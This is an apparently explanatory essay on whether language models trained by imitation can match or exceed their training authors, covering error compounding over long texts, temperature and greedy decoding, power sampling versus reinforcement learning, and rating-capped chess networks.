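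In the text experiment, a small GPT-2 had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket was closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string. Here, by contrast, the shortfall grew with the length of the string for the same number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings need a more complicated demonstrator, and the size of the demonstrator networks' weights did grow with length. This is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough measure of complexity.

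Using the same architecture for both networks guaranteed that an exact fit existed. Nobody can guarantee this for human text.

### When no setting of the network fits

Statisticians call it misspecification when no setting of a model's parameters matches the data distribution. The trained model can then only be compared with the best that the network can express. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how large the factor A has to be in a guarantee of the form

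$$D_H^2(p,\hat q)\le A\cdot\min_q D_H^2(p,q)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

where $\hat q$ is the trained model and the minimum is over every model the network can express. They show that ordinary log-loss training can have an A that grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the worst case it is infinite, because a single text to which a model gives zero probability makes its log loss infinite, however good the model is otherwise.

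A made-up example shows the effect of length. Suppose each text is a sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips, 1% of the texts have a special heading, and a network can express only two models. The patchy model is exactly right for ordinary texts but gives heads a probability of 1% instead of 50% under the special heading. The tilted model gives heads a probability of 55% on every flip. The patchy model's expected log loss per text is 16.1 nats above the entropy of the data and the tilted model's is 5.0 nats above it, so training produces the tilted one. If the reward is 1 for a sequence with between 450 and 550 heads, as over 99.8% of the real ones have, and 0 otherwise, the patchy model's average reward would be 0.99 and the tilted model's is 0.51.

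With only 100 flips, and a range of 34 to 66 heads, training would again pick the tilted model, which would score 0.99. Its error on each flip is the same, but over a long sequence the errors add up to output unlike any real text. The log loss puts so much weight on the patchy model's rare, terrible predictions that training rejects that model, even though its output is almost always fine.

In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator keeps A constant whatever the length, but it requires solving a min-max problem that is impractical for real networks. They also modify the log loss so that A grows no faster than H, up to logarithmic factors. This modification needs the demonstrator's probabilities at each step, which a corpus of human text does not record. They also find that, in the worst case, A grows at least in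 proportion to H for any method that trains by adding up a separate loss for each token, including DAgger and its relatives.

No fast method is likely to do much better. For a simplified model in which the features are fixed and only the last layer learns, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep A from growing substantially with length H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can reduce A to about H/K for any fixed K, but it needs more computation as K increases.

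These results describe the worst case. A multiplies the misfit of the best available model, so a bigger network that halves that misfit also halves the first term of the bound. Foster and colleagues also prove that the loss in reward from training with log loss does not depend on the horizon when some available model is close to the data in χ² divergence. This stricter measure of misfit becomes large when a model gives far too little probability to something that people write. By this measure, the patchy model in the coin example is very far from the data, although its samples are good. Nobody has measured whether large language models are close to their data in χ² divergence.

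### LeCun's exponential

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made the best-known argument that errors must pile up in language models. He gives it in his own words in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each token has some probability of taking the model out of the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of still being inside falls exponentially with the number of tokens. As a formula, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

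$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error probability of e = 0.001 per token, the chance that an answer stays correct is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000, and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. This assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption". When Fridman asked whether there might be a pull back towards the truth, LeCun said no, because fine-tuning can cover the questions most people ask, but almost all possible prompts lie outside anything a model has trained on. In September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still telling audiences that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", referring to models that generate text token by token.

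Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. The theorems suggest a third assumption, that e stays the same as texts get longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions it does not, because the chance of a departure anywhere in the text depends on the amount of data, not on the length. Rohatgi and colleagues' results give LeCun's argument more support. When the network cannot fit the data, the misfit may grow in proportion to length until the samples are useless. The chance of at least one error in LeCun's argument, 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, also grows roughly in proportion to length at first, since it is close to ne while ne is small.

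Text can also be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* makes this point against a version of the argument that equates leaving the distribution of human text with being wrong. A perfect imitator never leaves that distribution, and its long answers are correct exactly as often as people's, so how fast its accuracy falls with length depends on how fast accuracy falls in human writing. People check and revise their drafts, and often remove mistakes before publishing.

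### Measurements on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from the same assumptions as LeCun but draws a more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error fails the task, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is ln s / ln p. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times as long.

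They then measured whether p stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, and added that number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The models, from the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were finished assistants whose training went beyond imitation, so the results are more direct evidence about LeCun's claim than about pure maximum-likelihood training.

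All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the models did worse than LeCun's formula would predict from their early accuracy.

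Accuracy could fall over a long task because the context is long or because it contains the model's earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history had no errors, larger models did better, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy on turn 100 fell steadily, including in larger models. They call this self-conditioning. They score each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just an old mistake carried forward.

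We would expect a good imitator to show self-conditioning. A page with several wrong sums probably comes from someone who is bad at sums, so more wrong sums are likely to follow. Codex wrote more bugs after buggy examples for much the same reason. Sinha and colleagues also suspect that self-conditioning comes from predicting the most likely continuation. If so, errors are not independent, and each one makes later errors more likely.

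The effect of earlier errors disappeared in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. But the researchers' program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not go back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that don't think, so the change cannot all be due to the training. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

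Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not add more than about six numbers in one turn. With thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, handled 432. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and any one of them had ruined the answer, 80% accuracy over 2,176 additions would mean about one error in 10,000 additions, and each addition may take several tokens. The task is artificial, and a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel. Still, the result shows that a system generating token by token can perform thousands of operations with few enough errors, or enough repairs, that LeCun's exponential doesn't matter at that length. It is weaker evidence of what imitation alone can do, since reinforcement learning produced the thinking.

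The steps of a task can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several thinking models the solution strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move at a time, showing them only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, the chance of error was low on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to change places, it was near zero on most moves and above 50% on a few. Those few moves largely decide whether the model finishes. If the same wrong move comes up more than half the time, a majority vote over many attempts makes failure more likely. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so their difficulty doesn't depend only on the puzzle.

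As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé have the model write out eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagree. It does this from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote decides the moves where these overlap. On the puzzle with 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in none of the runs with single moves, 16% with voting and 56% with the look-ahead. On the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves, it succeeded in 76% with the look-ahead. With 50 runs each, some of that increase may be chance, but if the error rate per move were constant, the success rate should fall on the longer puzzle. Getting the first move right also made the following moves in the same answer more reliable, especially for GPT-5.2. So thinking models still depend on what they have just written, at least within one answer, and this can help as well as harm.

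In practice, accuracy over a long text depends on the number of tokens, where the hard steps are, and whether the model can recover from its mistakes. Some mistakes come from sampling, and a lower temperature can reduce them.

### A close fit limits gains as well

All these bounds concern how far a model can fall below its data. The same mathematics limits how far an imperfect fit can lift it above them. Let r(y) be a reward between 0 and R for a whole output y, let p be the data distribution and q the model. Their total-variation distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other:

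$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|=\sum_{y:\,q(y)>p(y)}\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)$$

The model gains most if all the extra probability goes to outputs with reward R and comes from outputs with reward 0. Its expected reward can therefore exceed that of the data by at most R times the distance. Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a loss, so

$$\big|\mathbb E_q[r]-\mathbb E_p[r]\big|\le R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

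Rohatgi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance to state a version of this, which guarantees that a well-fitted model's outputs are not much worse than the data. Replacing r with 1 − r in their inequality shows that the outputs are also not much better.

The model that answers Canberra 90% of the time when the data do so 70% of the time is at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.2 from the data, and its accuracy is higher by 0.2, the most that distance allows. Training works against such a gain because it reduces the excess log loss, which limits the distance. The excess log loss is the KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the TV distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A model within 0.005 nats of the best possible loss per answer is therefore at a distance of at most 0.05. If the data are right 60% of the time, that model is right between 55% and 65% of the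 time on questions drawn as they were in training.

The limit is loose for long texts because it depends on the distance between whole outputs, and differences of 0.001 per token can add up to 1 over a thousand tokens. At that point the inequality allows any gain in reward, but there is no reason to expect one, because the log loss contains no information about which errors would raise the reward. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 90% on the same questions requires moving at least 0.3 of its probability from wrong answers to right ones, whatever the method.

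## What lower temperature and greedy decoding remove

The cheapest way to move a model's probability onto fewer answers is to lower the temperature. This takes no further training and no information about which answers are right. Write q(y) for the probability the model gives to a possible next token y. At temperature T, the program that generates the text draws from

$$q_T(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')^{1/T}}$$

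instead. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the program squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Researchers call the general operation sharpening.

Lowering the temperature favors the more probable answers, whether or not they are true. An answer that is twice as probable as another at temperature 1 is four times as probable at 0.5. In the example of Australia's capital, 70% of the texts correctly name Canberra, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of that answer to 84%.

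How much sharpening helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose that 40% of the texts answer one question correctly, and the rest divide evenly among five wrong answers with 12% each. On another question, 45% of the texts are correct and the other 55% all repeat the same misconception. A perfect imitator would then be right this often:

| Temperature | Right answer at 40%, five wrong ones at 12% each | Right answer at 45%, one wrong one at 55% |
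|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

More people know the answer to the question in the last column, but greedy decoding never gives it. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, greedy decoding would raise the model's accuracy from 42.5% to 50%. It would remove the scattered errors, but the model would repeat the shared misconception every time instead of about half the time.

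### A vote among the authors

If each author always answers a question the same way, an answer's probability in the averaged distribution is the share of authors who give it, so greedy decoding returns the most common answer, even if far fewer than half of the authors give it. An author who sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another counts partly toward each.

The averaging has to come before the sharpening. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who have opposite bad habits. Suppose each chooses the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise one always plays the same bad move on the left of the board and the other always plays the same bad move on the right. Greedy decoding from either player alone would always choose the bad move. In their average, the right move has a probability of 40% and the two bad moves have 30% each, so greedy decoding always chooses the right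 one.

Their Proposition 1, that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best author, leaves open what happens at lower temperatures. Proposition 2 reduces that question to greedy decoding. Let $\hat f$ be the perfect imitator, $\hat f_\tau$ the same model at temperature τ, and $\hat f_{\max}$ the model under greedy decoding, which picks at random if several outputs tie for most probable. Then

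$$R(\hat f_{\max})>\max_i R(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some temperature τ between 0 and 1 such that $R(\hat f_{\tau'})>\max_i R(f_i)$ for every temperature τ′ from 0 up to τ. In words, the model beats its best author at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the most popular output beats the best author. The proof takes two steps. As the temperature falls to zero, the sharpened distribution approaches the greedy one, and since reward is linear in the probabilities, the reward approaches the greedy reward as well. If the greedy reward is strictly above the best author's, rewards close enough to it are too. The proposition gives no particular temperature and doesn't say how often the most popular output is any good.

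Zhang and colleagues write temperature scaling with exp(q(y)/τ) instead of the standard q(y)<sup>1/τ</sup> used above, which amounts to applying softmax to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. Taken literally, their formula would turn a 70–30 split into 60–40 at temperature 1. The propositions hold for either version because they only concern temperatures near zero, where both approach greedy decoding.

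Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases in which the most popular output is the best one. In Proposition 3 there is a single author, who knows the best output but chooses at random with probability ρ:

$$f_\rho(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho}{|\mathcal Y|}+(1-\rho)\,f^*(y\mid x)$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible outputs and $f^*$ always gives a best one. For any ρ below 1, the best output is more probable than any other. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.9, the author is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer 9% of the time. A model that imitates this author and decodes greedily is always right. It does better than the only author it learned from, but only by always giving the answer that author gives most often.

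Proposition 4 has k authors who are each perfect in one field and choose at random in all the others. They write equally often about every field. The average is then

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}+\frac{1}{k}\,f^*(y\mid x)$$

and again the best output comes out ahead in every field. As long as the test covers at least two fields, no single author can match that. With ten authors and ten possible answers, the one specialist contributes 10 points of probability to the right answer and the nine guessers contribute 1 point each, for the same 19% as before. The result depends on their guesses being random. If the nine non-specialists shared one mistaken belief, the wrong answer would have 90% and greedy decoding would be wrong every time.

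### Chess players with a rating cap

Real people don't err at random, so whether a vote helps has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues did this by training chess networks, which they call ChessFormers, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another only on games up to 1300, and a third only on games up to 1500. The networks aren't given the board, so they may produce an illegal move or a string that isn't a move. A network that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game. At very low temperatures the five attempts are practically identical, so this rule, if anything, puts low temperatures at a disadvantage.

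To rate each network, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games, 100 against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program. They had previously measured these levels' Lichess ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. They tested temperatures from 0.001, which is almost greedy, to 1.5, which makes play more random than the imitation itself. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first at about 1450. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Even by the lower estimate, the network capped at 1000 gained about 450 points, which is a large improvement. On the usual rating scale, a player with that advantage scores about 93% of the points.

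The researchers then looked at where in the game the improvement occurs. They took 100 games that the 1000 network had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each. They made the same comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

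| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's best move | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 gains an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the gain comes from a small number of positions, some with gains above 5 points, and temperature makes little difference in the rest. This fits the way weak players lose. They play reasonable moves for a while and then make a serious mistake at an important moment. If different players make different mistakes there, the good move is still the most common one. In one position shown by Zhang and colleagues, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and only one move avoids losing a lot of material. The network settles on that move as the temperature falls.

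The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a noisy 1500 player, but that a 1500 player is not just a noisy 2000 player. Stronger players' mistakes would then have more in common, and a vote would not remove them. To check this, they measured how much players disagree in the same position, using the entropy of the moves played divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. This is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. On average, it was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the games of players rated up to 1500.

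This supports the explanation only weakly. Better players agree more often because they find the good move more often, and the measure doesn't show whether they share their remaining mistakes. It also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data. Another possible explanation is that the two successful networks both stopped near 1500 because a network of this size can't play much better without being given the board position. All three networks were the same size, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

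The rarity of repeated positions also means that the vote is estimated rather than counted. Most middlegame positions never appear in the training games, so the network has to predict what players would do from their play in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it can do this. Its internal representations tend to group together positions in which the same side is winning.

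Zhang and colleagues report two smaller tests outside chess. On SQuAD 2.0, in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage, lower temperatures improved the scores of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters. In a simulation, five simulated labelers sorted points into ten classes, each using the correct rule distorted by its own random errors. A model trained on 10,000 of these points was more accurate than the best labeler when the labelers' errors were large enough and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

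### Votes on invented facts

With facts, unlike chess moves, researchers can control exactly how the training data's authors go wrong. Abreu and colleagues did this with their fictional knowledge graph, which they also used to confirm Proposition 1 at temperature 1. It contains about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 kinds, such as where somebody died or who heads a government. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, named the entities. It first invented some countries, then worked outwards through the graph, seeing the new names of each entity's neighbours before inventing the next name.

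The simulated authors write sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss," and the trained model has to supply the final name.

With 100 authors who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly under greedy decoding. It did much worse with few authors, as we would expect from a vote. If five authors each know 20% of the facts and never give the same wrong name, at least two give the right name for only 26% of the facts. For another 41%, only one author is right, so all five names tie and the right one wins a random tie-break one time in five. The vote is therefore right for about 34% of the facts in total. With 100 authors, about 20 give the right name and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right name usually gets the most votes.

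No author in the experiment could have scored more than about 20%, so this is a very large gain. But its size depends on how the researchers made the errors, which was at random and separately for each author. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so a vote isn't reliable in general. When GPT-3 repeated superstitions in TruthfulQA, the false answer was already the most common one among the people whose writing it learned from.

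### Likely tokens and likely texts

A chess move or a name is close to a single choice, but most texts consist of many tokens, and a program applies the temperature to each token separately. This differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model starts its answer with PLAN 40% of the time and with GUESS 60% of the time. PLAN has only one possible continuation, while GUESS has six equally likely ones, so each complete text that starts with GUESS has a probability of 10%.

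Suppose a model begins with PLAN with probability 0.4, which leads to one complete text, or with GUESS with probability 0.6, which leads to six equally likely texts. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first token and chooses PLAN with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the seven complete texts instead would give PLAN a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. Greedy decoding always starts with GUESS and produces a text of probability 0.1, even though the PLAN text has probability 0.4.

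Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the sharpened distribution over whole texts the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

Here p is the model's distribution over complete texts, and the exponent α corresponds to 1/T. Lowering the temperature sums the probabilities of all texts that begin with a given token and then raises the sum to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α before summing.

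Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as one correction factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token $w_t$ after the tokens so far, $w_{<t}$, is proportional to

$$p(w_t\mid w_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(w_t),\qquad \zeta(w_t)=\sum_{\text{continuations } c}p(c\mid w_{<t},w_t)^\alpha$$

The part before ζ is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The factor ζ is large if a token leads to a few likely continuations and small if it leads to many unlikely ones. In the example, ζ is 1 for PLAN and 6 × (1/6)², or 1/6, for GUESS. Multiplying by ζ changes the weights from 0.16 and 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.06. At the last token of a text, no continuation remains, so the two methods are the same.

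Karan and Du argue that the correction matters for reasoning, where a single early token can commit the model to an approach that is unlikely to work. But the power distribution favors texts that are individually probable, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the six GUESS continuations were six wordings of the same correct solution, the model would give that solution 60% of the time before sharpening and only 27% afterwards. A majority vote over complete answers avoids this problem because it counts different wordings together.

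### Power sampling and reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are known. The program writes a draft y, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then replaces the draft with the new version y′ with probability

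$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\,g(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,g(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

where g(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current draft is y. The denominator of the power distribution cancels. Repeated for long enough, this procedure is guaranteed to produce samples from the power distribution, but "long enough" may be far too long for real texts. To help it along, Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten attempts at revision after each block. They use α = 4 and propose revisions at a temperature of 0.25. By their estimate, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

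They compared the results with reinforcement learning by GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards a model for correct final answers. The problems used for GRPO training came from the same collection as MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version of a model solved in one attempt.

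| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
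| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for both Qwen models and beat it on programming for all three models. It used no reward and no information about which answers were correct. Its lead on HumanEval was very large for Phi-3.5-mini, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made that model worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini had also already been instruction-tuned, so the two Qwen base models are closer to the case of imitation alone.

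Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500, so most of the improvement did not require the power distribution. This is consistent with the idea of a vote, in that these models often give the right solution more probability than any particular wrong one, and plain sampling wastes that advantage. The scores don't show that the models surpass the people whose mathematics they learned from, because nobody has measured how often those people would solve these problems.

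### A dispute about the power distribution

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power samplers work for a different reason than the theory suggests. They find that at realistic budgets, the samplers never get close to the power distribution. As α grows, Karan and Du's algorithm rejects almost every revision that isn't more probable than the current draft, so it becomes a search for likely texts. Power-SMC, a faster sampler that develops many partial texts in parallel and copies the promising ones, has a related problem. In a run with 64 partial texts, the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings.

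If the samplers are only searching for likely texts, simpler searches should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried two. One generates several complete answers at a temperature of 0.25 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The other keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts after every 64 tokens and copies them to make 16 again. They also fine-tuned the original model with reinforcement learning to match the power distribution more closely. The reward was the text's log-probability under the original model, so this training also used no information about correctness. Each cell in the table gives the MATH500 score, then the GPQA score.

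| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Likeliest of several complete answers | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Repeated selection of partial texts | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
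| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, repeated selection recovers nearly all of what Power-SMC gains over a low temperature. The fine-tuned model did best on both tests with Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini, and failed completely with the base model, collapsing into very short answers. This failure follows from the definition, which favors short texts because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. A five-token reply with an average probability of 0.5 per token is 13 times as probable as a 600-token solution with 0.99 per token, and raising both to the fourth power makes it more than 28,000 times as probable. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the existing samplers avoid this collapse only because they never reach their target.

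In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently found a reason why Karan and Du's program would miss the power distribution. When a revision ends early, the program limits later revisions to the new, shorter length, so a draft can shrink but never grow back. In their two-token example, the program stays at a total-variation distance of 1/2 from the power distribution however long it runs, while a corrected version converges to it. They also warn that strong sharpening can trap a sampler in a plausible but wrong line of reasoning. Their own sampler therefore runs several chains with different values of α and exchanges drafts between them.

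Evidence also suggests that a better sampler does more than simple selection. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu changed only where revisions start. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, and rewriting from there seldom changes the approach. Their program more often starts from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, such as where a proof turns to induction or contradiction. When they restarted solutions 16 times from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions without a jump.

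With this change, Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.9% of MATH500, against 67.4% with revisions from random positions. Zhou and colleagues then compared their sampler with simple selection, which generates a batch of answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability, using the same number of tokens. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons when the batch came from plain sampling, and in five of six when it was sampled at a low temperature. This is evidence against the claim that picking a likely answer from a batch works just as well. It doesn't show that matching the power distribution causes the improvement, because revising from important decisions also makes the sampler better at finding likely texts.

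The three groups report very different accuracies for plain sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Karan and Du report 49.8%, Talwar and colleagues 39.0%, and Zhou and colleagues 35.9%. At a low temperature they report 62.8%, 63.1% and 62.3%. The gain from sharpening over plain sampling is therefore uncertain by more than ten points, but the additional gain from a power sampler is fairly consistent, at around five to ten points on this test. On GPQA the gains are mostly small. Zhou and colleagues measured 29.4% for plain sampling from the same model and 29.5% at a low temperature. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model has almost no preference for the right answer that any kind of sharpening could amplify.

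### Repetitive text

Sharpening suppresses uncommon choices whether or not they are errors. Suppose people write each word of a text by choosing between the same two words, and pick the more common one 60% of the time, independently of what came before. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned this distribution writes the common word 69% of the time, and with greedy decoding it writes it every time. A hundred repetitions of the common word is the most probable text of that length, but it is very unlike a typical one, and the probability of a person writing it is less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

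*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2 wrote dull text under greedy decoding, and also under beam search, which keeps several likely beginnings and extends them all. The model often got stuck repeating the same phrase, because after a few repetitions each new one raised the probability of another. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which leaves the temperature at 1 but draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together have, for example, 95% of the probability. This removes the very unlikely tokens that make plain samples incoherent and keeps most of the variety.

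Modern models loop less often than GPT-2, but the conflict remains for any method that searches for likely text. Choosing by total log-probability favours short answers. Choosing by the average per token corrects for length but can favour repetition, since a model predicts the tenth copy of a sentence almost perfectly. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, losing variety does little harm as long as sharpening doesn't remove the solution. In a story or a list of suggestions, sharpening may discard the unusual choices a reader would have valued.

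## How the context selects among authors

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer more frequent, but the context determines which answer is most probable. A question about tax law is more likely to appear on an accountant's page than a poet's, so most of the text that follows such questions is by accountants. Proposition 1 assumes that authorship does not depend on the context. Without that assumption, a perfect imitator can outperform every author it learned from, even at temperature 1.

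### The probability of each author

Let author i write a share $\pi_i$ of all the text, and let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that a text by this author begins with context x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that author i wrote a text beginning with x is

$$g(i\mid x)=\frac{\pi_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x)}$$

Statisticians call this a posterior probability. The best possible prediction of what comes next is each author's own prediction, weighted by the probability that this author wrote the context:

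$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

Minimising log loss leads a network towards this calculation without anyone programming it in, because the data distribution has this form whenever several authors wrote the data. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) expresses the prediction in the same way, with a hidden grammar in place of the author.

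The weights shift quickly as the context grows. Suppose two authors are equally likely at first, and each sentence is three times as probable from the first author as from the second. The odds in favor of the first author are 3 to 1 after one sentence and 81 to 1 after four, which is a probability of nearly 99%. When a perfect imitator starts from an ambiguous prompt, its first few sentences shift the weights towards one author, and the rest of the text imitates that author.

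### A lawyer and a doctor

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor write equal amounts of text. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of their text in their own field. The lawyer has then written nine tenths of the text about law, so a model's samples at temperature 1 answer legal questions correctly with probability

$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.3=0.84$$

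By symmetry, the model also scores 84% on medical questions. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, the lawyer would score 90% on the legal half and 30% on the medical half, and the doctor would do the reverse. Each would average 60%, which is 24 points below the model.

The model scores higher than the authors on the test, but it is no more accurate than its training text, where 84% of the answers are also correct. The authors score lower because the test requires them to answer questions they usually don't write about. On each question, the model is still less accurate than the better author, who is right 90% of the time.

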